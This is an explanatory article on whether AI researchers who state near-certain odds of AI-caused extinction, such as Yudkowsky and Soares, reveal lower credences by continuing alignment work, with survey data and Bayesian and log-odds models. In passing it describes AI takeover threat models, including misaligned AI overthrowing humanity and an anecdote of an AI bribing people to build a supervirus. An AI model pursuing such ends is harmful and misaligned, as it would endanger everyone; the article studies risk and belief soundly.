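# Whether Near-Certain AI Pessimists Who Keep Doing Technical Work Really Hold Lower Odds of Doom

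## The pessimists, their stated odds and their work

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers say that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, yet several of them have spent years on research meant to make it safe. Critics argue that nobody would work that hard on a problem they thought was hopeless, so these researchers must privately think humanity's chances are better than they say in public. The researchers and their defenders reply that work can be worth doing even if it is very unlikely to succeed.

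Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He joined in 2014 and, according to Khan's notes to a podcast interview, *Nate Soares*, went on to write many of the institute's core technical agendas, including *Agent Foundations for Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. In 2025 he told Vox, in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, that the odds of such an AI killing us all were "above 95 percent". That estimate may raise the question of what the agendas were for, though much of the research came before it and MIRI has since changed its strategy. Roman Yampolskiy, whom Scribner (2026) describes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* as an AI safety scientist, has put the chances of doom at 99.99%.

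### Credence, p(doom) and alignment

A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). P(doom) is a person's credence that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. It is usually quoted as a percentage. A p(doom) of 99.5% means a 1 in 200 chance of avoiding such a catastrophe. A near-certain pessimist is someone who states a p(doom) of about 95% or more, at least if AI development continues on its present course.

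No standard method produces these numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that each one rests on a personal judgement about when powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to make safe and how well governments will cope. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer and Nobel laureate, puts his at 10% to 20%, and Scribner quotes him calling any such estimate "a wild guess". Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. The *List of p(doom) values* maintained by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, adds that people often leave out the time horizon, so one person's figure for the next decade sits beside another's for all time.

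*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) defines alignment roughly as the problem of getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably. Soares explained why he thinks this is hard in an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Evolution gave humans a taste for sweet and fatty food, which led them to eat well for most of history but stopped doing so once they invented fast food. New technology had turned a small gap between what the training rewarded and what it was for into a large one, and Soares expects the helpfulness of today's AI systems to fail in a similar way. He fears superintelligence, meaning AI that outthinks any human and humanity as a whole. Technical work is research on making AI systems safe or aligned, and does not include policy work, advocacy or public communication.

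### What Yudkowsky and Soares have said

Critics most often quote the figure given by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Soares. In a New York Times profile of September 2025, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *DoomsdAI*, the reporter recalls that at their first meeting Yudkowsky gave a 99.5% chance that AI was going to kill him. The profile does not date that meeting. Vox repeats the figure and adds that Soares objected even to the word "risk". He said that people in a car heading for a cliff do not discuss "gravity risk", they shout to stop the car.

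It would be unwise to rely on the exact decimals. Field cites a 2024 post for a p(doom) of 99% from Yampolskiy, while Scribner reports 99.99%. These odds of doom are almost the same, but they imply survival odds of 1% and 0.01%, a hundredfold difference that matters to someone deciding whether research is worth the trouble.

Yudkowsky now objects to stating such odds. "Stop making up these numbers," he told the New York Times in the same profile. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he complains that people trade p(doom) figures like astrological signs and that two people with the same figure may have wildly different models of the problem. He says his own intuitions come as rough log odds (the logarithm of the probability of survival divided by the probability of doom), which he would rather not force into a percentage. He adds that his best-known statement of despair,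 a 2022 post about "death with dignity", gave no absolute number. A critic who holds him to 99.5% is therefore relying on a remark he made in conversation, of a kind he now avoids. Nothing in the thread or the profile suggests that he has grown more hopeful.

### Doom on the present course, and doom overall

The first complaint in the thread, "you want action-conditional doom", is the most relevant to the puzzle. A conditional p(doom) is the probability someone assigns to doom if people act in a particular way. An unconditional p(doom) also accounts for how likely people are to act that way.

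The book's thesis is conditional. In the wording DT Next gives, everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". The thesis makes no forecast for a world in which nobody builds one, or in which the techniques or the understanding of AI have changed substantially. Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that someone has to tell people what is happening "and then see how the world responds", which suggests he thinks the response could still change the outcome.

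It is less clear whether the percentages carry the same condition. The New York Times reporter gives the 99.5% chance without one. Vox places both men's figures right after the book's claim about what a superintelligence would do, which suggests a condition, but it does not print the question either man was answering. Soares's car analogy is perhaps the best clue, because a passenger who shouts "stop" believes the car can stop and is certain about what happens if it doesn't.

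The gap between the two kinds of figure can be wide. Write B for the event that someone builds superintelligence on the present course. Then

P(doom) = P(doom | B) × P(B) + P(doom | not B) × P(not B)

A person might put doom at 99.5% given B, see a 20% chance that a treaty or another change of course prevents B, and allow a 5% chance of doom even then. The 20% and the 5% are invented for illustration. This person's overall probability of doom is 0.995 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 81%. They can state both 99.5% and 81% without contradiction, but a listener who has heard only the 99.5% will think they have retreated when they say 81%.

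Katja Grace, who led the largest survey of AI researchers on the subject, makes a related point in *Doom as a bad method not a utopia trade off*. She argues that the odds of doom depend on the route taken to AI, so it makes little sense to speak of the odds for "AI" as such. Someone deciding whether to drive to a new job at 200 miles an hour should compare that with driving at a normal speed, not weigh the chance of a fatal crash against the appeal of the job. But one commenter under *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* warns against odds that assume a particular route. The commenter argues that nobody will build superintelligence with exactly today's techniques, so a figure for that case may badly overstate the real danger, and listeners will keep mistaking it for a forecast.

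The book's condition would no longer hold if a treaty stopped the building or if research changed the techniques and the understanding. Someone who sincerely puts the odds of doom at 99.5% under that condition could therefore do technical research to change it. This does not settle the matter in the pessimists' favour, because a person who also thinks a treaty and a research breakthrough are both very unlikely would have overall odds close to the conditional ones. Yudkowsky sounded like such a person in 2022, when he wrote that humanity would not solve alignment "or even try very hard".

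### How unusual these figures are

Near-certainty is rare among AI researchers. Grace's 2023 survey went to 2,778 of them in several versions, one of which asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered that version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A mean so far above the median suggests that a minority gave much higher figures. Given that mean and median, at most about 15% of respondents can have answered 95% or more, and only if everyone else answered as low as the median allows. The real share is very likely much smaller.

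The survey is three years old, and AI has improved enormously since. The 2026 paper put an adapted version of the question to the audience at a public event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band and the mean was 50.5%, which is about ten times the researchers' median but far below 95%. The paper warns against a simple comparison with the researchers. Audience members had chosen to attend, they picked from bands instead of typing a number, and their version of the question added the word "unimpeded" in brackets. The added word makes the question more conditional, and it is unknown how much of the difference it explains.

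Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of the 1,090 he emailed, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. He did not ask for probabilities, although people sometimes cite the survey for the spread of p(doom). Some 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". On the second statement, academics averaged 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. But there were only about ten safety researchers, and most came through the fellowship programme that funded the study. The result is equally consistent with a field whose members mostly put p(doom) at 20% and one whose members mostly put it at 95%.

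Public figures who give numbers mostly give moderate ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts extinction within the next decade at over 10%, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). At the low end, Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports on a project that uses AI systems as forecasters, which put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 at under 5%. Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky top PauseAI's list, above a mock entry for ten trigger pulls at Russian roulette, which would kill the player about 84% of the time with six chambers and a fresh spin before each pull.

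People can also understate their odds of doom. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a respondent to a similar 2020 survey recalls feeling uneasy about entering 65% when respected colleagues would probably enter 10%, for fear of making the community look weird. The respondent still entered their real estimate of 65%. This is one person's memory, but it suggests that embarrassment can lower a stated p(doom), whereas critics of the near-certain pessimists suspect only that the stated figures are inflated.

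### Three claims that sound alike

"We are doomed" can mean at least three things: that doom is nearly certain, that nobody will solve alignment in time, or that no technical work can help. People, including the critics, easily switch between these claims.

The first leaves some probability of survival, and research might add to it. Near-certainty about the total doesn't determine how much one more researcher would change it. The second is narrower, because "in time" depends on how much time there is. A person may expect alignment research to finish too late at the current pace of AI development and still want it well advanced in case a treaty slows that pace. Partial results might also help, for instance by exposing a dangerous system early enough for someone to act. Technical work could also bear on the three open questions that the book's thesis depends on, according to Lawfare's review: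 how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

Only the third claim makes technical work pointless, and some people hold it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's thread assumes that robust alignment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle, and concludes that policy should centre on a permanent halt. That recommendation fits the belief, but if the commenter took a job in alignment research, that would need explaining.

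Yudkowsky's position is different, though at times only slightly. He told Vox that aligning a superintelligence is possible in principle, but that humanity has no idea yet how to do the engineering. He is scathing about the work so far. When the New York Times reporter asked whether progress in mechanistic interpretability (the study of the inner workings of AI models) had changed his view, he compared the question to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed his mind about rocks falling off cliffs. That comes close to the third claim as applied to existing research, but he has not gone that far about research in general.

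A 2021 survey came close to measuring the distinction. Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes both. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, in one question because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" and in the other because of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Someone who gives a high answer to both thinks that things will go wrong and that more research could have prevented it, and so has an obvious reason to do research. Someone who gives a high answer about AI systems but a low one about research comes much closer to saying that technical work would make little difference, yet both people could give the same p(doom).

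### The conduct in question

Critics draw their inference from several kinds of behaviour, most plainly research. But choosing technical work need not mean that a person thinks it is the most effective option. Jacob Tsimerman announced just after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026 that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, and he has since founded an institute for it. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) reports that he readily admits a treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more. He thinks the problem needs everyone's help.

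People who work at the companies that build the systems draw more suspicion, since they may be speeding up what they fear. Vox reports that some of Yudkowsky's early followers took such jobs hoping to make the companies safer. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly backed him and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Hubinger's stated odds, however, are far from near-certainty. Someone who thinks extinction is somewhat more than 10% likely, and believes his research might lower that figure, has good reason to do the work, so his job is no reason to doubt his number. The suspicion is reasonable only for the few who put the odds at 95% or more.

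A donor who expects the world to end but pays for technical research raises the same question. So do private choices unrelated to AI research, such as whether someone who expects everyone to die within twenty years still pays into a pension or will bet on the prediction.

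## The argument that continued work reveals a lower credence

Paul Bloom, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, once attended a festival panel on AI where a computer science professor gave a 99% chance that AI would drive humanity extinct in about ten years. The professor made the audience laugh as he explained how an AI could use bitcoin to bribe people online into creating a supervirus. Afterwards Bloom asked how this view affected his own life, and whether he saved for his children's education or for retirement, but the professor avoided the questions.

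Bloom granted that the answers were none of his business. But if he had to bet, he wrote, the professor stayed silent partly because he saw where the questions were leading and did not want to admit that his views had "no effect at all" on how he lived.

The guess about the savings is reasonable, since someone who had emptied his pension and enjoyed an audience would probably mention it. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* that Soares no longer saves. But critics of the near-certain pessimists need a further step to get from an unchanged life to a false belief. The economists Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan take a similar step when they challenge pessimists to bet money on their forecasts.

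### The charge against careers

Careers give critics more evidence of what someone believes than pensions do, because a career is public and takes up most of a person's working life, while pensions are private and people often save out of habit.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote of Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, "He is a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'," according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people can.) LeCun thought Amodei must be "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", or else have such a high opinion of himself that he trusted nobody else with the technology. Only dishonesty gives any reason to think that Amodei is less worried than he sounds, since a corrupt or conceited man could believe his own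 warnings and still build AGI. Amodei is also not a near-certain pessimist, and LeCun's complaint is about building AI rather than making it safe. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, raises the same puzzle more gently, asking why people at the AI companies are building something they think could destroy the world.

The blogger Alex Wennerberg writes more directly about research in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026). He discusses the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who, in a long and carefully qualified post, gave a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would end normal life within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage. Wennerberg writes that if he saw a 10% to 50% chance of extinction next year, he would be out of his mind and certainly would not be "making pretty charts about it". He is just as baffled by Hubinger, who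 seems to him to have come to terms with a possible apocalypse by taking a safety job at a leading AI company.

Wennerberg contrasts these researchers with the protest group Stop AI. Its members have chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters, and some lived in homeless shelters when they moved to Oakland to campaign. People may call the protesters mad, he says, but nobody accuses them of not believing what they say. He thinks the researchers are sincere too and have trained themselves to keep cool heads, but he wonders why they have such trouble persuading anyone else that they mean it.

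His contrast separates two complaints that critics tend to run together. The first is that nobody spends years on a problem they think is hopeless. The second is that nobody who expects to die soon would carry on as normal. Stop AI's members are plainly not carrying on as normal, but the first complaint applies to them as much as to any researcher. If doom is nearly certain whatever anyone does, chaining yourself to a gate is no more useful than writing a paper. Yet nobody doubts the protesters' sincerity, which suggests that people judge sincerity by visible fear and sacrifice, and give little weight to whether the activity makes sense at the stated odds.

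The two complaints also depend differently on the odds of doom. If calm looks strange at 20%, it should look stranger at 99%, but futility becomes a serious objection only as the odds approach certainty. Shlegeris and Hubinger therefore have to explain only their calm, while Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy also have to answer the objection that their work is futile.

### The argument in premises

Applied to research, the inference runs as follows.

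1. The person states a p(doom) of 95% or more.
2. The person has kept doing technical work for years.
3. Someone who really held that credence would probably do something else.
4. Someone with a moderate credence, and the right skills, would probably keep doing technical work.
5. So the person's real credence is probably lower than the one they state.

The first two premises are documented, although the stated figure may assume that AI development stays on its present course. Few people would dispute the fourth, so the argument depends almost entirely on the third.

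Critics can make a good case for this argument. A speaker gives up nothing by saying "99%" on a festival stage and may gain attention, whereas years of research take time he could have spent on other things. When a statement that required no sacrifice conflicts with a choice that did, it is sensible to trust the choice. Giving up is also a common response to hopelessness, as two participants suggested in a discussion within the field of Yudkowsky's idea of dying with dignity. Neither was trying to discredit him. One wrote that at the odds of success Yudkowsky seemed to accept, they might have abandoned alignment research altogether. The other thought it more dignified to get whatever else one could from the remaining time than to continue with something truly futile.

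The "something else" in the third premise covers several quite different lives:

- campaigning for a treaty or a ban, on the grounds that research will come too late
- charity whose benefits arrive before the end, such as treating disease or relieving hunger this year
- time with family
- pleasure, on the principle that there is no point in saving any of it for later

A person who leaves research to campaign for a treaty still thinks that people can prevent doom, and has only changed their mind about how. Yudkowsky and Soares's book is itself a piece of campaigning. Someone who turns to charity, family or pleasure instead may have given up on survival. The critic therefore has to show that a sincere pessimist would consider research useless or clearly worse than campaigning, and a high p(doom) is not enough to show either.

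Wennerberg also suggests an unflattering motive that would weaken the third premise. He suspects that many of the people who warn of doom take a certain pleasure in the apocalypse. They can imagine themselves as heroes fighting a machine army, which is glorious whether or not they win. He offers no evidence beyond his own impression. If he is right, these people would keep working at almost any odds, and we could infer very little about their credence from their work.

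### Three ways to hold a lower credence than one states

"They don't really believe it" could mean that the pessimists are lying, that they are deceiving themselves, or that they have put too high a number on a sincere but vague conviction. Their continued work does not support these three claims equally.

A liar knows that their credence is lower but says 99% anyway, perhaps to get attention or donations, or to frighten people into acting. *AI Doomer Doublethink*, a sceptic's essay, divides the people who warn of extinction into true believers and "grifters". It argues from who gains from the fear, chiefly AI companies that can then demand a free hand to beat China, and does not mention how anyone spends their career. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers a related charge, that the companies' warnings are a scheme to raise their share prices. He replies that many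 company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned. This is good evidence against a commercial motive, but it does not rule out simpler ones, such as wanting attention.

A research career is poor evidence that a pessimist is lying about the odds of doom. Someone who privately thought doom unlikely and only wanted attention could give talks without doing the mathematics. Years of technical work that few people will read suggest that the person is at least seriously worried.

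Self-deception is harder to rule out. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "belief in belief" for the conviction that it is good to believe something, which a person can have without believing the thing itself. Yudkowsky popularized the idea among his readers in a 2007 essay, using a story from the astronomer Carl Sagan. A man says there is a dragon in his garage. When a visitor offers to look, he says it is invisible, and when the visitor proposes throwing flour to reveal its outline, he says flour passes through it. The man always knows in advance which excuse he will need, so at some level he must expect to find an empty garage. Bloom had a similar suspicion about the professor, who he thought knew where the questions were going.

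Matt Ball makes the comparison with religion in *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity* (2026). He writes that if he really believed death led to endless ecstasy, he would yearn to die, yet believers don't live that way. He complains that "none" of the people who predict an AI apocalypse have changed their lives either. That is too strong, given Soares's pension and the Stop AI members who slept in shelters, though it may be true of many others.

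The philosopher Neil Levy gives a reason to be cautious about this argument. In *Believing in Shmeliefs* he examines the theory that people who report very odd beliefs, such as that the Earth is flat, have mistaken something they merely imagine for something they believe. He argues that some of these reports are insincere, and that the content of the beliefs can explain much of the remaining evidence. Levy observes that nobody forgets that unsupported objects fall, while other reported beliefs seem to stay isolated and not affect behaviour. The belief that AI will kill everyone, on an unknown date and by an unknown method, could easily be of the second sort. It gives little guidance about what to do from day to day, so a person might truly hold it and live much as their neighbours do.

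The mildest possibility is that the speaker is sincere but the number is rough. *Varieties of Doom* describes its author giving 12% in private conversations, even though p(doom) did not match any specific belief in his head. Axios similarly reports that a 10% figure inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Neither example fully applies to near-certainty, because someone who was simply unsure would be unlikely to choose 99%. But "99%" might be shorthand for "I have looked for a way out and can't find one", and someone who uses it that way may not distinguish it from 90%.

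This reading fits best with Yudkowsky's own call for people to stop making up such numbers. It is also the hardest to test by looking at what people do, because someone who puts the odds of doom at 90% might well do the same work as someone who puts them at 99%.

### How much the work should change an observer's mind

The inference is a claim about evidence, so Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given new information) can show how strong the inference is. The numbers below are illustrative.

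Suppose that 100 people say doom is nearly certain, but only 60 of them believe it and the other 40 hold a moderate credence. Suppose also that those who believe it each have a 0.6 probability of continuing technical work, and the moderates 0.9. Then 36 people in each group keep working, so half of those still working believe what they say. An observer who was 60% confident that a speaker was reporting their real credence should therefore drop to 50% on learning that the speaker still does technical work.

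In symbols, write R for "the stated credence is real", M for "the real credence is moderate" and W for "the person keeps working":

P(R | W) = P(W | R) × P(R) / [P(W | R) × P(R) + P(W | M) × P(M)]

= (0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.5

The table keeps the 60% starting point and the 0.9 for moderates, and changes only the probability that a real near-certain pessimist carries on.

| Probability that a real near-certain pessimist keeps working | Confidence that the stated credence is real, after seeing the work |
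|---|---|
| 0.85 | 59% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 33% |
| 0.07 | 10% |

If the probability that a sincere pessimist would stay in research is 0.85, the work is almost no evidence of a lower credence. To be 90% sure that the stated credence is not real, a critic has to claim that only about one sincere pessimist in fourteen would stay, which is a strong claim to make about people the critic has not met. Only the ratio matters between the probability that a sincere pessimist does this work and the probability that someone with a lower credence does. If these were 0.06 and 0.09, because few people of any opinion do this kind of work, the observer would still end up at 50%.

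Critics can improve their case by adding evidence. Suppose a person does research, saves for retirement and seems perfectly cheerful, and each of these facts is two-thirds as likely for a real near-certain pessimist as for a moderate one. The observer's confidence that the person is a near-certain pessimist then falls from 60% to 50%, then 40%, then about 31%. But this calculation treats the three facts as independent, and they probably aren't, since a steady and conventional temperament would produce all of them in someone sincerely convinced of doom. The second and third facts should then count for less than the first.

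The starting figure can also mislead if it already takes the work into account. Most people with an opinion of Yudkowsky's sincerity have known all along that he worked on alignment, so if they now lower their confidence because of that work, they may be counting it twice.

It is hard to say how probable doom must seem before a sincere pessimist would quit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that key staff members publicly endorsed Coxon's warning but stayed at Anthropic. People can evidently share much the same fear and make opposite decisions about their jobs. But this doesn't show what they would do if they put the odds of doom at 99%. The pessimists the public hears from are also a poor guide, because anyone who became certain of doom and quit to be with their family has probably stopped giving interviews.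 Sincere pessimists may therefore quit more often than it appears. Those who stay would presumably say that the threshold for quitting depends on what another year of research could still change.

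## The reply that work depends on the difference it can make

Near-certain pessimists can answer the critics by saying that p(doom) is the wrong number to look at. Whether a piece of work is worth doing depends on how much it would change. In the simplest case,

value of the work = what is at stake × marginal difference

where the marginal difference is the change in the probability of survival that one person's work brings about. P(doom) appears nowhere in this formula. A patient with a 99% chance of dying has good reason to take a drug that cuts it to 98%, while a patient with a 10% chance has no reason to take a drug that does nothing.

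However, a very high p(doom) limits how much difference someone's work can make. If they put survival at 1%, and that figure already assumes they will carry on working, their work can add at most one percentage point to the chance of survival. That limit is still high, since 1% of the 8 billion people alive today is 80 million.

*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that priorities would be almost the same whether p(doom) were 1% or 99%, because people should try as many projects as possible either way. One reader objected that the biggest risk is not necessarily the best one to work on, since you have to multiply the size of the risk by the difference you can make. Another, who works on setting priorities, would have preferred a credible estimate of p(doom) to billions of dollars for reducing the risk, partly because the estimate would help companies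 decide how long to delay a release for safety testing.

A reply in the same discussion claimed that cutting p(doom) from 10% to 1% or from 99% to 90% would make the future ten times as valuable in expectation. Only the second cut would, because it raises the probability of survival from 1% to 10%, while the first raises it from 90% to 99%. But each cut adds nine percentage points to the probability of survival and multiplies the odds of survival by 11.

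### The S-shaped curve

The effect of a piece of work is easiest to compare in log odds, the form in which Yudkowsky says his own intuitions come. With s for the probability of survival,

log odds = ln[s / (1 − s)]

An even chance gives log odds of 0, a 1% chance gives about −4.6 and a 99% chance about +4.6. Plotting s against the log odds produces an S-shaped curve, called the logistic curve, which is almost flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. Its slope is s(1 − s), so a small push of size δ in the log odds changes the probability of survival by about

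s(1 − s) × δ

The slope is 0.25 at s = 50% and 0.0099 at s = 1%, so the same push raises the probability of survival about 25 times as much when it starts at 50% as when it starts at 1%.

One reader of Yudkowsky's 2022 post, who disagreed with most of its factual claims, offered a model that would justify assuming a researcher's push is the same size wherever humanity sits on the curve. Suppose humanity survives if its alignment research turns out better than some threshold, and the final quality is partly luck. If the luck follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavy tails, equal improvements in the average quality add equal amounts to the log odds of survival, wherever the threshold lies.

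The same reader liked log odds because they let optimists and pessimists agree about progress. He imagined a breakthrough that cut his p(doom) from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Both changes roughly double the odds of survival, though his looks far more impressive. Another participant compared the problem to picking a combination lock in the dark. Learning the first digit leaves a tenth as many combinations to try, whether the lock has three dials or ten.

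### A career compared with a donation

To see when p(doom) should change someone's mind, suppose that one research career adds one millionth to the log odds of survival. That is a small push, and it would take about 690,000 such careers to double the odds. The expected number of present-day lives the career saves is then

8 billion × s(1 − s) × 0.000001 = 8,000 × s(1 − s)

| P(doom) | Probability of survival | Lives saved in expectation |
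|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2,000 |
| 90% | 10% | 720 |
| 96% | 4% | 307 |
| 99% | 1% | 79 |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 40 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.8 |

Now suppose the same person could take a well-paid job instead and give $50,000 a year to charity for 30 years. At $5,000 a life, the $1.5 million would save 300 people. Research saves more lives than the donations at a p(doom) of 90% and fewer at 99%. The two are equal at about s = 4%.

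The $5,000 figure is reasonable. On a page last updated in November 2025, the charity evaluator GiveWell (2021) estimates that the average cost per life saved by its four top charities over 2022 to 2024 ranged from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for malaria nets. GiveWell (2026) estimated that the $427 million it directed in the year to January 2026 would save 86,000 lives, or one for just under $5,000. The true cost per life was probably lower, because the $427 million also paid for other things, while the 86,000 comes only from grants aimed mainly at preventing deaths. The ranking reverses at a survival probability of 5.7% if a life costs $3,500 to save, and at 3.5% if it costs $5,500.

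On these assumptions, a person's choice of work is evidence of how likely they think doom is. Someone who cares only about people alive today and accepts the one-millionth push should do research if they put doom at 90%, but give to charity if they put it at 99%. If they say 99% and do research anyway, they may have made a mistake or may not believe the 99%.

The curve is symmetrical, so optimists would fail the same test. A researcher with a p(doom) of 1% also saves only 79 people in expectation and should also be paying for malaria nets. But critics do not usually conclude that such a researcher secretly expects something worse.

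### How far the break-even point can move

The figure of one-millionth is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* defines a microdoom as a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe and estimates how many one career averts. Its simplest model assumes that the field could grow from 350 people to 10,000 and lower the risk by ten percentage points, with each new person contributing equally, so each career averts about 10 microdooms. A model in which each new person contributes less than the last gives 49. If 10% of researchers account for 90% of the impact, the median researcher averts 31 microdooms, but the mean is 286 because a few people pull it up.

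All of these models assume a risk above 20%. At a p(doom) of 20%, averting 10 microdooms means shifting the log odds by about 60 millionths. With a shift that large, research saves more present-day lives than the donations unless the chance of survival is below about 0.06%. Research would therefore save more at Yudkowsky's p(doom) of 99.5%, but not at Yampolskiy's 99.99%. With a shift of one ten-millionth, the donations save more at every p(doom).

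A person's career therefore reflects their view of the product of s(1 − s) and δ, and an observer cannot easily separate the two factors. Someone who says 99% and stays in research may privately think 90%. They may also sincerely think 99% and believe that their own push is four millionths, which would be enough to justify the work. In that case, staying would reflect a high, and possibly accurate, opinion of their own abilities.

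The estimate also depends on how luck is distributed in the model. If the career still saves 2,000 people at s = 50%, but luck follows a normal distribution instead of a logistic one, the number saved at s = 1% rises from 79 to about 134. With a Cauchy distribution, in which extreme luck is much more common, it drops to about 2. Nobody has the data to determine which distribution is right for a problem that humanity faces once.

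#### Future generations

The comparison has so far counted only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later. For someone who puts the odds of doom at 99%, research matches the donations once about 30 billion lives depend on the outcome, instead of 8 billion. At today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, the extra 22 billion people would be born in about 170 years. The threshold rises to about 60 billion lives if the odds of doom are 99.5%, and to about 3 trillion if they are 99.99%.

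People who write about the far future often use much bigger numbers. One reader of the microdooms estimate cites a figure of 10^36 people who could eventually inhabit the Milky Way. If that many lives are at stake, research does more expected good than malaria nets at any p(doom) anyone has stated, so a critic can infer almost nothing about someone's p(doom) from their choice to do research. Even a critic who distrusts arguments in which a huge payoff makes up for a tiny probability needs to know what a person counts as a benefit before using that person's career as evidence. Yudkowsky does seem to count the future. One defender of his 2022 post describes its aim as making it more likely that humanity survives and produces "a flourishing civilization".

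#### Doom that comes soon

If doom came soon, it would also cut short both the giving and the lives it saves. Suppose doom, if it comes, comes in ten years. The donor then has time to give only $500,000, which saves 100 children. If everyone dies at the end of the decade, those children will have gained about five years each on average, since the donor saves some at the start and others just before the end. At s = 1%, and allowing 65 more years for a child who escapes doom, the donations buy about 560 years of life.

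The researcher also has only a third of the time, so the push shrinks to a third of a millionth and saves 26 people in expectation instead of 79. But each of them gains the rest of a normal life. At 40 years each, that is about 1,060 years, nearly twice what the donations buy. The break-even point falls from s = 4% to about s = 0.5%.

Bloom asked about the professor's savings on the assumption that someone who expects doom soon should behave very differently. That may well be right for private choices, but expecting doom soon makes research look better relative to malaria charity, because doom would undo most of the good the charity had done.

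### Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity"

In a post published on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky said he expected humanity to fail at alignment, so he urged people to help it die with "slightly more dignity". He measured dignity in humanity's log odds of survival. A project that doubles those odds earns one bit of dignity, even if the chance of survival is so small that it only goes, as he put it, "from 0% to 0%".

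He thought it more dignified, for example, if someone heroically warned a company's managers and was ignored than if nobody tried. He agreed that enough bits would in principle add up to survival, but he told readers not to get their hopes up. He also allowed that his model of the problem might be wrong in a way that made things easier.

The date and the title led some readers to wonder whether Yudkowsky was serious. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Soares read and endorsed. According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky used "0%" loosely but meant everything in the post except two jokes. One was the title, which announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, though that is more a way of framing one's feelings than a strategy. The other was the answer to the last question, which half pretends that the whole post is an April Fool's joke.

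Bensinger added that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and that pessimism was not new at MIRI. The Financial Times had reported in 2014 that Soares saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Bensinger says that Soares later grew more hopeful for a time, putting the odds of success in the double digits, and then lost that hope.

The 2014 figure is useful because Soares joined MIRI that year. It comes from a newspaper's paraphrase and concerns safeguards, so it is not quite a p(doom), but it suggests that he already expected the effort to fail when he began writing research agendas. Habit cannot explain why someone would start such work, though it might explain why a researcher who became pessimistic late in their career would stay.

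Some people at MIRI were less pessimistic. Five of its researchers answered Bensinger's 2021 survey. Two gave 96% and 98% on its question about AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, but the other three gave between 66% and 70%. The technical work of those three needs no special explanation.

### Whether the measure excuses the work

One reader suspected that Yudkowsky had chosen log odds to justify working on alignment when the chances of success are close to zero. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* interprets the choice similarly. It describes three ways to stay motivated when a goal looks hopeless (changing your psychology, your beliefs or your goals) and says that Yudkowsky proposes the third. The new goal is to raise the log odds of survival, which a person can always do a little, even though survival itself is all or nothing.

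The post partly supports this suspicion. Yudkowsky introduces dignity by saying it may be hard to feel motivated when even doubling the odds makes no visible difference. But this framing does not motivate everyone. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the log-odds goal for the sake of argument but calls the talk of dying depressing.

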